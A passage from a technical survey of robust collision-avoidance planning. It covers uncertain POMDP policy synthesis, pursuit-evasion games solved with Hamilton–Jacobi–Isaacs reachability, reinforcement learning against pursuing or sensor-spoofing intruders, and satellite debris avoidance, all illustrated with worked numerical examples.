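Setting λ to 0.5 gives a floor of 0.63, and setting it to 1 gives 0.62. Setting it to 0.8 gives 0.66, which equals the worst case found by hand. Because everything here is linear, the highest floor always equals the worst case. The solver can therefore treat λ as one more unknown, and one suitable value is enough to prove that infinitely many constraints hold. Cubuktepe and colleagues use one extra variable for each bound, which keeps the expressions linear.

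One obstacle remains. In states where the ownship has a choice, the constraints multiply an action's probability by the value of the state it leads to, and both are unknown. Such products make the problem *non-convex*, so that a solution no small change can improve may still be far from the best. The method replaces each product y · z with a straight-line approximation around the current values ŷ and ẑ:

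y · z ≈ ŷ · z + ẑ · y − ŷ · ẑ

If the current policy climbs with probability 0.5 and the next state is worth 0.8, the product is 0.4. If these change slightly, to 0.6 and 0.9, the approximation gives 0.53 and the true product is 0.54. For a larger change, to 0.9 and 0.3, the approximation gives 0.47 when the true product is 0.27. The method therefore confines each new solution to a *trust region* around the last one. Initially, every action probability and every value may change by a factor of up to 2.5 in either direction.

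The approximated constraints may contradict one another, so the solver may also violate them at a steep penalty, which ensures that it always returns something to work with. Starting from a policy that chooses every action with equal probability, the method repeats the following steps:

1. Fix the current policy and use robust value iteration to compute its exact worst-case value on the combined model.
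2. If that value meets the target, stop and return the policy.
3. If it misses the target but beats the best value so far, keep the policy and enlarge the trust region. Otherwise go back to the previous policy and shrink the region.
4. Approximate the products around the policy just kept, solve the resulting linear program and take its solution as the next candidate.

The check in the first step makes the result trustworthy. With the policy fixed, only the worst-case probabilities remain to be found, and the check finds them by repeating the earlier hand minimisation over all states. An error in the straight-line approximation can waste an iteration, but it cannot make a bad policy appear to meet the target. If the trust region shrinks almost to nothing before any policy reaches the target, the method returns its current policy, and the designer can try again from another starting point.

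### Why the result is only locally optimal

The method compares a policy only with similar ones, so it can settle on a policy that no small change improves, even though a very different policy would be better.

For example, suppose an ownship decides twice whether to climb or descend, and its policy has no record of the first decision when it makes the second. Climbing both times succeeds with certainty, descending both times succeeds with probability 0.8, and mixing the two always fails. If x and y are the probabilities of climbing at the first and second decision, the chance of success is

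x · y + 0.8 · (1 − x) · (1 − y)

If a search starts with x and y both at 0.5, climbing more often makes success more likely, and the search ends at certain success. If it starts with both at 0.4, climbing less often makes success more likely, and the search ends at a success probability of 0.8. It stops there because any small increase in x or y makes failure more likely.

The returned policy's worst-case value is still correct, but the method cannot show that no better policy exists. A failure to reach the target therefore does not prove that the target is impossible.

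### Listing the corners instead

*Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization* (Suilen, Jansen and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from largely the same team, removes the infinitely many constraints in a different way. The distributions that fit a set of intervals form a flat-sided shape, and for fixed values the worst distribution is always at a corner. The intervals in the table above give a shape with six corners, whose expected values range from 0.66 to 0.92, so six constraints are enough.

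The number of corners grows quickly with the number of possible outcomes. Ten outcomes with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.15 produce 252 corners, and twenty outcomes with probabilities between 0.025 and 0.075 produce 184,756. Dualisation needs only a few dozen extra variables in either case. Suilen and colleagues point out that in typical test problems each action has few possible outcomes, which keeps the list of corners manageable.

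The two methods also treat the products of unknowns differently. Suilen and colleagues split each product into a convex part and a part they replace with a conservative linear bound. Any solution that satisfies the resulting constraints without penalties therefore also satisfies the original ones. However, they must solve a quadratic problem at every iteration, which is harder than the linear problem Cubuktepe and colleagues solve. Cubuktepe and colleagues rely on the exact check to catch errors, while Suilen and colleagues use a similar check mainly to stop sooner. Suilen and colleagues computed only policies without memory, although they noted that a designer could add memory by enlarging the model.

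Their largest model had 175,861 states, and the method reached a one-hour time limit on that model's strictest targets. Cubuktepe and colleagues solved models of up to 476,009 states. When they ran the older method on their own problems, it did about as well as theirs on small models and slightly better on one with 36,048 states, but it ran out of memory on one with 108,000. The number of states is only a rough guide to difficulty, since the older method had handled 175,861 states elsewhere.

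### Learning the memory

Both methods require the designer to decide in advance how much memory the policy gets. Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, use a neural network to determine this, and turn the game against nature into a training procedure. They pick one ordinary POMDP from the uncertainty set and compute a controller for it. They then find the POMDP in the set that is worst for that controller, compute a new controller for that POMDP, and repeat.

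The controllers come from a *recurrent neural network*, which updates an internal summary of the past after every observation. The network learns to imitate QMDP, the approximation described in the last section, on simulated runs of the current POMDP. An algorithm then sorts the network's summaries into a few groups, and each group becomes one memory state of a finite-state controller. The conversion matters because robust value iteration gives a guaranteed bound on a finite-state controller's worst case, while nobody can compute a neural network's worst case exactly.

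Galesloot and colleagues compared this with the method of Cubuktepe and colleagues on an aircraft problem and three grid games, scoring each controller by its worst-case expected cost. Their median result over 20 runs was better on three of the four problems when the older method had three memory states, and on all four when both could use nine. The older method did worse with nine memory states than with three. Extra memory cannot make the best possible controller worse, because the extra states can go unused. Galesloot and colleagues suggest that the additional variables trap the search in poorer local optima.

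The new method is slower, averaging 86 minutes on the game Evade, compared with less than 15 for the older method with three memory states. It also did worse than the older method on Intercept, a game in which the player must look for a moving target, probably because QMDP is poorly suited to such searches. On Evade, controllers trained on one POMDP from the middle of the intervals did at least as well in the worst case, so planning for the worst probabilities did not always help. On another game, Avoid, training on POMDPs drawn at random from the set gave very poor results.

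Other recent work replaces the intervals with a finite list of candidate models. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) looks for one policy that works well for every model on the list. This suits a designer whose experts disagree about whether the intruder is a glider or a survey drone, because a model partway between the two may not make sense. According to *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026), planning for the worst model on such a list over a limited number of steps is in the same complexity class as planning for a single known POMDP. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) and *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) address a closely related problem, in which the true model is hidden among several candidates.

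### Odds fixed once or chosen again

An interval of 0.7 to 0.9 for a sensor's accuracy can mean either that the accuracy is unknown but fixed throughout the encounter, or that it may vary within that range from second to second.

Suppose the intruder is equally likely to be above or below, and the ownship gets one reading of "above" and then one of "below". If the sensor's accuracy is fixed at any value, the two readings cancel and the probability that the intruder is above returns to 0.5. If the accuracy can change between readings, the first may have been 90% reliable and the second 70%, or the other way round. The probability could then be anywhere from about 0.21 to 0.79, so the ownship has a much less precise estimate.

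*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the distinction with a delivery drone. A dented rotor blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but constant probability, while wind makes the probability change during the flight. In a mixed case, a city tries out different positions for its no-fly-zone monitors, so the drone's chance of detection can change at first but stays constant once the monitors are in place.

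If the ownship can observe the state and the probabilities in each state are independent of those in others, the best worst-case value is the same whether the probabilities stay fixed or change within their intervals. The best policy then needs no memory, so changing the probabilities from their worst values can't lower the reward further. Bovy and colleagues prove that the two values can differ when the state is hidden. The ownship's policy then depends on past observations, and probabilities that change in response to what has already happened can lower its reward. In a small example built for the proof, the best guaranteed reward is 66⅔ with fixed probabilities and 65½ with changing ones. This one constructed example gives little indication of how large the gap would be in a realistic encounter.

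The best reward the ownship can guarantee also depends on whether nature sets the probabilities before or after the ownship acts. In another example by Bovy and colleagues, that reward is 150 if nature must set them first and 30 if nature can respond to the ownship's action.

In the toy problem, with one second left and the aircraft level, the worst-case cost was 0.45 because nature could raise the chance of a climb to 0.35 against a climbing ownship and the chance of a descent to 0.35 against a descending one. The intervals do not allow both at once. If nature must fix the probabilities before the ownship manoeuvres, the ownship can choose at random between climbing and descending with equal probability, which lowers its worst-case cost to 0.40. The lower figure applies if the intruder has not noticed the ownship and so cannot adapt to its manoeuvre, but the higher one may be needed if the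 intruder is watching.

Bovy and colleagues classify Suilen's and Cubuktepe's methods as assuming that nature moves first and the probabilities stay fixed. Most earlier methods let nature choose the probabilities again at every step, after seeing the action. A guarantee against changing probabilities also covers fixed ones, because nature can repeat the same choice at every step, but the reverse does not hold.

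Controllers with memory complicate this classification. Galesloot and colleagues point out that their check allows the odds for the same aircraft state to vary with the controller's memory state, which could not happen with a fixed-odds intruder. The computed worst case is therefore a pessimistic bound, and the controller may do better than it but not worse. The same caution presumably applies to the check used by Cubuktepe and colleagues, which also runs on a model that combines states with memory.

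Bovy and colleagues also translate these problems into a standard type of two-player game in which each player sees only part of the state. They use this to prove that a best worst-case value always exists when the number of steps is limited, but do not settle whether one exists when the number is unlimited. Two more recent papers, both from 2026, also connect robust POMDPs with such games: *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, by Latha, Reji and colleagues, and *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*.

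### An opponent that picks the odds

Papers on uncertain POMDPs often call nature's choice adversarial, but the word has a narrower meaning here than when it describes a drone that rams another aircraft. Nature chooses the probabilities, and the intruder's move is then drawn at random from them. In the table above, nature can raise the probability of the steeper descent to 0.3, but 70% of intruders will still do something else.

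Even so, this opponent behaves more like a pursuer than the intruder modelled from traffic data, because nature can choose different probabilities in each state, making a descent more likely when the ownship is below and a climb more likely when it is above. The resulting intruder tends to move towards the ownship but is never certain to.

That tendency weakens quickly. In the aircraft model with the widest probability range used by Cubuktepe and colleagues, the probability that the intruder accelerates in a particular direction lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If it is 0.8 every second, the intruder has about an 11% chance of accelerating that way for ten seconds in a row, whereas a real pursuer would always do so.

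Both synthesis methods also require every possible transition to keep a probability above zero, whatever nature chooses. If nature could set some probabilities to zero, it could change which states are reachable, and Suilen and colleagues note that the problem would then be harder in theory. This requirement means that wherever the model gives the intruder more than one possible manoeuvre, nature can never make one of them certain.

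A designer can bring the probability of sustained acceleration in one direction close to certainty by widening the intervals. With an upper bound of 0.99, ten seconds of such acceleration would have a probability of about 90%. But intervals this wide barely constrain how the intruder flies, and the traffic data that might have justified a milder response then have little influence on the policy.

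Widening the probability ranges does not help with a manoeuvre that the designer left out of the model, such as the sudden reversal into a climb in the first section's example. Its lower and upper bounds are both zero, so a policy can meet its target for every probability within the ranges and still cause a collision with an intruder that performs the manoeuvre.

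## Planning against an intruder that chooses its moves

In an uncertain POMDP, the worst-case probabilities can make an intruder likely to turn towards the ownship, but the intruder still draws each move at random. A *pursuit-evasion game* replaces those probabilities with a second player, the intruder, who sees the ownship and always picks the manoeuvre that is worst for the ownship. The designer specifies only the intruder's limits, such as its speed, its sharpest turn and its fastest climb. If the ownship can counter every manoeuvre within those limits, it can avoid the intruder whatever the other pilot intends.

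### The game and its equation

The game's state x usually describes the intruder's position and motion relative to the ownship. It changes at the rate f(x, a, b), where a is the ownship's control input and b is the intruder's. A function g(x) measures clearance, for example the distance between the aircraft minus the required separation, so it is zero or negative when they are too close. The ownship tries to maximise the clearance and the intruder tries to minimise it.

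Let V(x, t) be the clearance at the end of the encounter if the aircraft are in state x at time t and both sides play as well as possible from then on. At the end, V equals g. Over a short step of length Δ before that,

V(x, t) = maxₐ min_b V(x + f(x, a, b)Δ, t + Δ)

This has the same form as the robust Bellman equation, except that the opponent now picks a manoeuvre instead of a set of probabilities. If the step is very short, the right-hand side is V(x, t) plus Δ times the rate at which V changes along the path. Subtracting V(x, t) from both sides and dividing by Δ leaves

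∂V/∂t + maxₐ min_b ∇V · f(x, a, b) = 0

This is the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation*. The gradient ∇V gives the change in V for a small increase in each state variable, so its product with f is the rate at which the two manoeuvres change the clearance. A computer solves the equation on a grid, backwards from the end, much as dynamic programming does for ACAS X.

In this form the equation measures clearance only at the final instant, so an ownship could score well even if it had flown through the intruder earlier. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, fix this by letting the intruder freeze the game once the aircraft are too close. The max-min term in the equation then becomes min(0, maxₐ min_b ∇V · f). As the calculation moves back in time, V can fall but never rise, and it ends up as the smallest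 clearance at any moment of the encounter.

Where V is positive, the ownship can keep the aircraft apart whatever the intruder does by choosing the input a that attains the maximum, which the solution also supplies. Where V is negative, the intruder can force a loss of separation however well the ownship flies. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, call these states the effective unsafe set. It includes the states in which the aircraft are already too close, and many more in which they are still far apart. A less skilful intruder may well fail to force a loss of separation from those more distant states, but the ownship can no longer guarantee that the aircraft will stay apart.

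Outside the unsafe set, the ownship can fly its normal route. It must apply the optimal input only when it reaches the boundary, where the best manoeuvre barely avoids the intruder.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games* (Margellos and Lygeros, 2009) adapts the game to an aircraft that must reach a target and avoid another aircraft, with the wind as the opposing player. *Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Spacecraft Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies the game to satellites.

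### Who moves last

The order of max and min determines which player can react to the other. In maxₐ min_b, the intruder picks b already knowing a.

Whether the ownship can avoid an intruder can depend on which aircraft chooses its move last. Suppose the two are at the same height with one second left, and each can climb 100 feet, descend 100 feet or stay level. If the intruder chooses last, it can copy the ownship's move so that they finish at the same height, but if the ownship chooses last, it can always finish at least 100 feet away.

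Mitchell and colleagues give the intruder the advantage because they would rather compute an unsafe set that is slightly too large than one that is too small. Their intruder follows what they call a *non-anticipative* strategy, which can respond to the ownship's current actions but not its future ones. An intruder that knew the ownship's future manoeuvres would be stronger still, but no real pilot has that knowledge.

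In continuous time, an intruder usually gains little by reacting instantly, since reacting a tenth of a second late works nearly as well. According to Carnegie Mellon University's Intent Lab, a robotics group, a player needs to see only the current state to play optimally when the two players' inputs affect the motion separately. This applies when two pilots each steer their own aircraft.

### Two aircraft in the horizontal plane

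The main example in the paper by Mitchell and colleagues has two aircraft flying level at constant speed, each controlling only how fast it turns. Three numbers describe the state: how far the intruder is ahead of the ownship (x), how far it is to the left (y), and the angle between their headings (ψ). If the ownship's speed is v₁ and the intruder's is v₂, then

dx/dt = −v₁ + v₂ cos ψ + a·y

dy/dt = v₂ sin ψ − a·x

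dψ/dt = b − a

The terms a·y and a·x appear because the intruder's position, as seen from the ownship, rotates when the ownship turns. The equations are linear in each turn rate and no term combines the two, so each player's best choice is to turn left or right at the maximum rate, except in states where turning makes no difference to V.

The unsafe set extends many miles in front of the ownship but only a little way behind it, because the ownship is always moving forward. Mitchell and colleagues checked their program against about 240,000 points on the set's boundary, which can be calculated exactly when the two aircraft are identical. The average error was less than 3% of a grid cell and the largest was about one cell. The computed boundary can fall on either side of the true one, so a designer who wants a strict guarantee has to add a margin.

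They also tested the method on air traffic records from the Oakland control centre, which covers northern California and Nevada. For each pair of aircraft, they took the speeds and turn rates from the data, treated each aircraft in turn as the pursuer, and checked whether it was inside the other's unsafe set, using a required separation of five nautical miles. In about 1,600 cases, the method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

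That is a surprisingly low number of false alarms for a method that assumes the other pilot is trying to collide. But the aircraft were airliners flying at high altitude under air traffic control, with modest turn rates. The test also covered only detection. A controller resolved the conflict that Mitchell and colleagues describe in detail by sending one aircraft down to 24,000 feet, so we can't tell from the data whether an avoidance turn would have worked against a real pursuer.

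### The same climb against different intruders

This example, with made-up limits, shows how much depends on what the designer assumes the intruder can do. Two aircraft are at the same altitude, 20 seconds from closest approach, when the ownship's system orders a climb. The ownship's pilot reacts after five seconds, accelerates upwards at 0.25 g to 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) and holds that rate. Reaching that rate takes 3.1 seconds and gains 39 feet. The remaining 11.9 seconds add 297 feet, for a total of about 336 feet.

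The intruder can also accelerate at 0.25 g, but its climb rate is limited. In the worst case, it reacts to the order immediately and starts climbing during the ownship pilot's five-second delay. With a limit of 500 feet per minute, it climbs about 162 feet in the 20 seconds.

| Intruder's maximum climb rate | Height it can recover | Separation left |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ft/min | 162 ft | 174 ft |
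| 735 ft/min | 236 ft | 100 ft |
| 1,000 ft/min | 316 ft | 20 ft |
| 1,500 ft/min | all 336 ft | 0 ft |

An NMAC requires less than 100 feet of vertical separation, so the climb guarantees avoiding one only if the intruder cannot climb faster than about 735 feet per minute. An intruder that can climb at 1,500 feet per minute can cancel the climb completely. Switching between climbing and descending does not help the ownship, because an intruder with the same limits can copy each change.

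The intruder's reaction time also matters. If the intruder starts climbing only when it sees the ownship climb, one that climbs at 500 feet per minute recovers 121 feet instead of 162, and the highest climb-rate limit that still allows a guarantee rises to about 1,015 feet per minute. An intruder that climbs as fast as the ownship can stay within 100 feet of it only if it starts less than four seconds after the ownship does.

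Under the 2010 model of random accelerations, the same climb looks almost perfectly safe. The intruder would have to drift up by at least 236 feet, and the standard deviation of its altitude after 20 seconds is only about 50 feet, so the chance of that is a few in a million. That may be a fair estimate for ordinary traffic, but it does not apply to a pilot who is following the ownship.

### Learned planners and the opponents they meet

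As with ACAS X, the size of the grid limits how realistic the model can be. Mitchell and colleagues found that problems with three state variables were quick to solve, and those with four or five were slow but feasible. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to split some larger problems into smaller ones, but a full model of two agile drones, with the position, tilt and rotation of each, has far too many variables for an ordinary grid.

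*Reinforcement learning* does not need the grid. A neural network controls the ownship in a simulator, each step produces a reward or penalty, and training gradually adjusts the network to increase the total reward. The network learns only from situations that occur in training, so the choice of opponent largely determines which intruder manoeuvres it learns to handle, much as the limits on b do in the game.

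The simplest intruder flies straight. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Obstacle Avoidance for UAS in Continuous Action Space Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a drone to reach a goal while staying at least 150 metres from three intruders. All four aircraft flew at 20 metres per second. Each intruder started at a random position with a random heading and kept that heading for the whole episode. After 30 million training steps, the drone kept the required distance in all 500 test episodes.

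With no failures in 500 tests, the true failure rate is probably below 0.6%, but this applies only to intruders like those in training, because the test episodes came from the same distribution. Training did not require the network to handle an intruder that turned towards it. Planners that do not use learning often make similar assumptions about the intruder. In *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2016), the intruder also flies at constant speed and does not react to the drone's path.

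Intruders can instead follow a randomised policy. *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer, 2019) started from a table of action scores computed for two aircraft and extended it to several intruders by acting on the most threatening one. It then trained a network to correct the scores for crowded airspace. During training, the intruders avoided other aircraft by choosing actions at random from the uncorrected policy with a *softmax* rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its score. If an intruder has only two possible turns, with scores of 1 and 0, it picks the better one about 73% of the time.

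These intruders react to the ownship but sometimes make poor choices, so the ownship cannot rely on perfect cooperation. Li and colleagues report more efficient flight than with the uncorrected methods, at a high level of safety. But the intruders only occasionally depart from a collision-avoidance policy, so a string of mistakes that amounts to pursuit is very unlikely.

### Opponents that learn too

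*Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* describes the closest learned counterpart of the pursuit-evasion game. Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) trained two drones with identical manoeuvring abilities together, one to catch the other in a net and the other to escape. The pursuer first found a quick way to catch an evader that was still learning to fly, and overfitted to its predictable movements. When the evader improved, the pursuer's results collapsed until it found a new strategy. This cycle happened several times.

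Eventually both sides' scores levelled off. Gavin and colleagues take this as a sign that the pair was approaching a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The levelling off is weaker evidence than a solution of the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, which accounts for every manoeuvre within the limits, because two networks can also stop improving when a better manoeuvre exists but neither has found it.

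In *self-play*, each side trains against the latest version of the other, and some pairs never settle on stable policies. Suppose an ownship learns to climb and its intruder learns to climb after it. The ownship switches to descending, the intruder follows, and the ownship goes back to climbing, which works again because the intruder has unlearned how to follow a climb. *AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how policies oscillate in this way and networks lose skills they don't need against the current opponent.

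Their remedy is to keep old versions of both the pursuer and the evader. Half the simulations train the pursuer against evaders drawn from the whole training history, and the other half train the evader against past pursuers. In the example above, the ownship would then meet intruders that follow climbs and intruders that follow descents, so it could not rely on either direction alone. A refined version uses past win rates to avoid training against opponents that are already beaten or far too strong. Tang and colleagues flew the resulting policies on real drones in an indoor arena without further training.

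Both projects studied capture and escape, which differs somewhat from collision avoidance. Gavin and colleagues penalise contact between the drones' bodies. Tang and colleagues reward the pursuer for keeping the evader close and in view, but penalise both drones for getting too close to each other. Neither project trained a pursuer to ram the evader, so good results against these pursuers do not necessarily carry over to an intruder that does not try to avoid its own destruction. A designer could change the reward, or train an opponent to look for failures in a finished policy.

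### Opponents that falsify what the ownship senses

The pursuers described so far can affect the ownship only by how they fly. Another kind of adversary instead corrupts the information the ownship receives. Drones often rely on positions that other aircraft broadcast. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) lists false aircraft signals as a known risk and cross-checking against independent sensors as a defence.

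A policy that can outmanoeuvre a pursuer may still fail if the intruder's reported position is wrong. With an error of 60 metres, an ownship that appears to be just outside the unsafe set may already be inside it. A policy that tolerates false positions may also be unable to evade an intruder that chases it.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) studies corrupted satellite positions in simulated delivery traffic. Drones follow fixed routes that cross and merge, and avoid one another only by speeding up or slowing down. All use the same policy, so none is hostile. At each step, an adversary has probability R of replacing a drone's observations of the traffic with false ones. It can change each position coordinate by up to 60 metres, speeds by up to 2 metres per second and headings by up to 5 degrees.

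Finding the worst false picture exactly would be slow. Zongo and colleagues use a shortcut based on V, a network's estimate of future reward:

false reading = true reading − maximum error × sign(∂V/∂reading)

Each reading shifts by the full permitted error in whichever direction lowers the estimated reward. For example, if a drone is 200 metres ahead and its position and the ownship's each shift 60 metres towards the other, the drone appears only 80 metres ahead. The proof that this shortcut is accurate assumes a smooth V, and Zongo and colleagues note that their network is not smooth everywhere.

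They first trained an ordinary policy on correct data. They then trained a copy further with corruption rates of up to 50%, adding penalties for reacting differently to true and false pictures and for departing from the original policy's behaviour on true ones. They tested both policies in 100 simulated episodes at each corruption rate and counted an NMAC whenever two drones came within 100 metres.

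| | Ordinary policy | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest corruption rate with almost no NMACs | about 25% | about 35% |
| NMACs per episode at 95% corruption | about 18 | about 5 |

With correct data, the robustly trained policy was about as safe as the other policy. Both extra penalties were necessary. With only the penalty for reacting differently to false data, the policy had many NMACs even without corruption, while with only the penalty for drifting, it deteriorated sharply above about 50% corruption.

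The robust policy keeps collision rates near zero at up to 35% corruption, about ten percentage points more than the ordinary policy can tolerate. The gap between the two policies is much larger at extreme corruption rates, but there even the robust policy has several near mid-air collisions per episode. The ordinary policy was the only baseline, so the comparison does not show that this kind of training is better than other robust methods, such as adding random noise to the readings.

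The simulated adversary is also limited. It starts afresh at every step, so one false reading may contradict the next. Zongo and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink against errors that are persistent and consistent. The shortcut also favours false readings with a low estimated reward, which will usually make the traffic look more dangerous than it is. Errors that hide a real conflict would tend to raise the estimate, so the policy gets less training on them.

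Their theory bounds the expected loss of reward by an amount proportional to R. However, with the discount of 0.99 used in the experiments, the bound at 35% corruption is useful only if the policy reacts almost identically to true and false information, so the evidence for safety comes from the simulations.

*Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) combines tampering with the controls in training and falsified observations in flight. During training, an adversary partly controls the drone, and the executed action is (1 − α) times the drone's choice plus α times the adversary's. Training with different values of α produces a set of policies. In flight, the system tracks how well each policy has been working, gives more weight to recent results, and switches to one that seems to suit the current attack. Panda and Guo report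 shorter paths and more conflict-free flights than with existing robust methods. However, the system needs some experience of the attack to choose a policy, and a drone may not have time to gather it in the last seconds before a collision.

### Is the worst case too cautious?

Kochenderfer objected that worst-case methods alert too often, and the vertical example supports him. If every aircraft might climb at 1,500 feet per minute and is flown to cause a collision, the ownship cannot guarantee vertical separation from one that starts at the same altitude. Alerting earlier does not help, because the intruder can copy a long climb as easily as a short one. The calculation gives every vertical manoeuvre the same value of zero, so it gives no reason to choose one over another, although in ordinary traffic almost any prompt climb would work.

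The Oakland data had few false alarms, so worst-case methods are not always this cautious. But a five-mile separation standard leaves much more room than the last 20 seconds before a possible collision.

One option is to assume tighter limits on the intruder. Lowering the limit from 1,500 to 500 feet per minute means the same climb guarantees 174 feet of separation, where before it guaranteed none. Mitchell and colleagues set limits for each aircraft from traffic data, which is reasonable for airliners under air traffic control. They also warn that the game can be too pessimistic when a quantity is uncertain but constant, such as an aircraft's exact speed, because it lets the value jump back and forth within its range.

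Tighter limits can also come from an agreement. *Reachable Set Approach to Collision Avoidance for UAVs* (2015) looks for the loosest restrictions on one aircraft's controls that still leave the other a safe path. This works if the restricted aircraft accepts them. A non-cooperative intruder has not agreed to any restrictions, so the limits on a hostile one have to come from what the aircraft can physically do.

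A designer can also keep the wide limits and penalise the intruder for unlikely behaviour. The general form of the game in the tutorial by Bansal and colleagues allows this, because its running cost can depend on both players' inputs. In the vertical example, suppose the score is the final separation in feet, plus 200 points if the intruder exceeds 500 feet per minute, and the intruder tries to minimise it. Cancelling the climb leaves no separation and scores 200, while staying within 500 feet per minute scores 174, so the planner treats the slower intruder as the worst case. With a penalty of 100 points, cancelling the climb would score 100 and be the intruder's best choice again.

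The penalty is usually based on an estimate of how rare the behaviour is, so the plan again depends on traffic statistics. The penalty also weakens the guarantee, because the score of 174 is no longer a minimum separation. An intruder that ignores the penalty can still finish at the ownship's altitude, and a pilot who intends to collide has no reason to avoid manoeuvres just because other pilots rarely fly them.

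## Modelling hostile and uncertain neighbours in orbit

A planner can avoid a piece of debris with only an estimate of where it is and how fast it is moving. If a neighbour can change course on purpose, the planner also needs a model of its behaviour, but there is far less evidence to base that model on than radar provides for aircraft.

### Collision probability from an uncertain position

The US Space Surveillance Network tracks objects in orbit, mostly with ground radar, and warns satellite operators of predicted close approaches, called *conjunctions*. Kim, Al-Husseini and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Decentralized Multi-Spacecraft Collision Avoidance under Communication Constraints*, report more than 600,000 warning messages a day in 2023, three times the 2020 rate. Luna, Ortiz Couder and Vargas-Acosta (2026), in *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for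 Space Debris Avoidance*, write that a typical satellite in low orbit receives hundreds of warnings a week, of which about two need an analyst's attention. Operators commonly move an uncrewed satellite if the probability of collision exceeds one in 10,000.

That probability comes almost entirely from tracking error. Two objects in low orbit usually pass at several kilometres per second, so their paths are nearly straight during the encounter and only the plane perpendicular to their relative motion matters. Let d be the predicted miss distance in that plane, σ the standard deviation of the tracking error in each direction, and R the distance between centres at which the objects touch. If R is much smaller than σ,

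P ≈ R² / (2σ²) · exp(−d² / (2σ²))

The table uses made-up values of 10 metres for R and 500 metres for d.

| Tracking error σ | Collision probability |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 1 in 54 million |
| 200 m | 1 in 18,000 |
| 500 m | 1 in 8,200 |
| 5,000 m | 1 in 500,000 |

Only the third case would trigger a manoeuvre. The first has a low collision probability because accurate tracking shows that the object will miss. The last also has a low probability, but only because the debris could be almost anywhere, and better tracking might show that it is heading straight for the satellite. *Space AI* (2025) describes the result in practice as many alerts of widely varying credibility.

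Kim and colleagues point out that the error estimates are often poorly calibrated. An operator who believes that σ is 200 metres when it is really 500 will leave the satellite where it is. If σ could be anything between those two values, the collision probability is highest at about 354 metres, where it is 1 in 6,800.

### The price of waiting

Operators often wait for better tracking data before they decide, but a later manoeuvre needs more propellant. A small forward push raises a satellite's orbit, which lengthens each lap, so the satellite falls behind where it would have been. The lag is roughly three times the change in speed multiplied by the time since the push. A push that adds one centimetre per second produces a lag of about 2.6 kilometres after a day, but only about 170 metres after one 95-minute low orbit.

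The same arithmetic applies to tracking errors. If the estimate of the debris's forward speed is wrong by one centimetre per second, the forecast of its position a day later is wrong by 2.6 kilometres.

For a single conjunction with a known error distribution, engineers can calculate the manoeuvre directly. Vega, Arrizabalaga and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Maneuver Planning for Spacecraft Collision Avoidance*, find the lowest-energy burn that reduces the collision probability to a chosen level. If no burn can reach that level, their method returns the one with the least risk. They replace the original non-convex problem with a convex one, and in their tests the solution was also optimal for the original.

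### Debris avoidance as a POMDP

Repeatedly deciding whether to wait or burn, with imperfect information, is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Spacecraft Autonomous Decision-Planning for Collision Avoidance* (Bourriez, Loizeau and Abdin, 2023) uses the positions and velocities of the satellite and the debris as the state. The satellite has 625 possible actions, which combine five thrust values in each of three directions with five timing options. It loses reward when the collision probability exceeds one in 10,000, when it burns fuel, and when it strays from its planned orbit.

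The observations are the true positions and velocities plus Gaussian noise, which represents both sensor error and error in the orbital model. Bourriez and colleagues call the orbital model error epistemic, but they treat it as random noise with a known distribution. A designer who does not know how wrong the orbital model is would instead need an uncertain POMDP, which allows ranges of probabilities.

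Bourriez and colleagues replace the belief with a recurrent neural network. Training it requires many examples of collisions, but few are available because a collision usually destroys the objects involved and leaves little data about how it happened. They therefore construct encounters by working backwards from the collision. They pick a random collision time, compute where the satellite will be then, place a piece of debris close to that point, and give it a velocity that leads there.

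They trained the network on one such scenario and then on 200. Its training error fell and its reward rose in both cases, with better results on the larger set. But they report no collision rates, so the results show that the network was learning but not how often it would prevent a collision.

Luna and colleagues do report success rates for a more recent learned planner, which flies a simulated geostationary satellite through debris. Training became harder in three stages, as collision courses became more frequent and the debris radius grew from 25 to 100 metres. They then tested each method over 1,000 episodes.

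| Method | Episodes without a collision | Average speed change used |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner | 97.5% | 888 m/s |
| Another learning method (DQN) | 38.0% | 148 m/s |
| Single calculated avoidance burn | 27.5% | 12 m/s |
| Rule-based controller | 20.7% | 438 m/s |
| No manoeuvre | 0% | 0 m/s |

The learned planner's speed change of 888 metres per second uses up about a quarter of the satellite's mass at the engine efficiency assumed in the simulator. In five of the successful episodes, the satellite ran out of fuel. Luna and colleagues attribute the high fuel use to a reward that put too much weight on avoiding collisions.

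The encounters are also unlike ordinary conjunctions. A satellite that did nothing collided after 64 seconds on average, while real operators usually have hours or days to respond. The planner also received the exact position of every piece of debris, which removes the main difficulty of avoiding it. The 97.5% therefore applies to emergency avoidance with perfect position data. Luna and colleagues also describe the baselines used for comparison as dated.

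### Neighbours that change course

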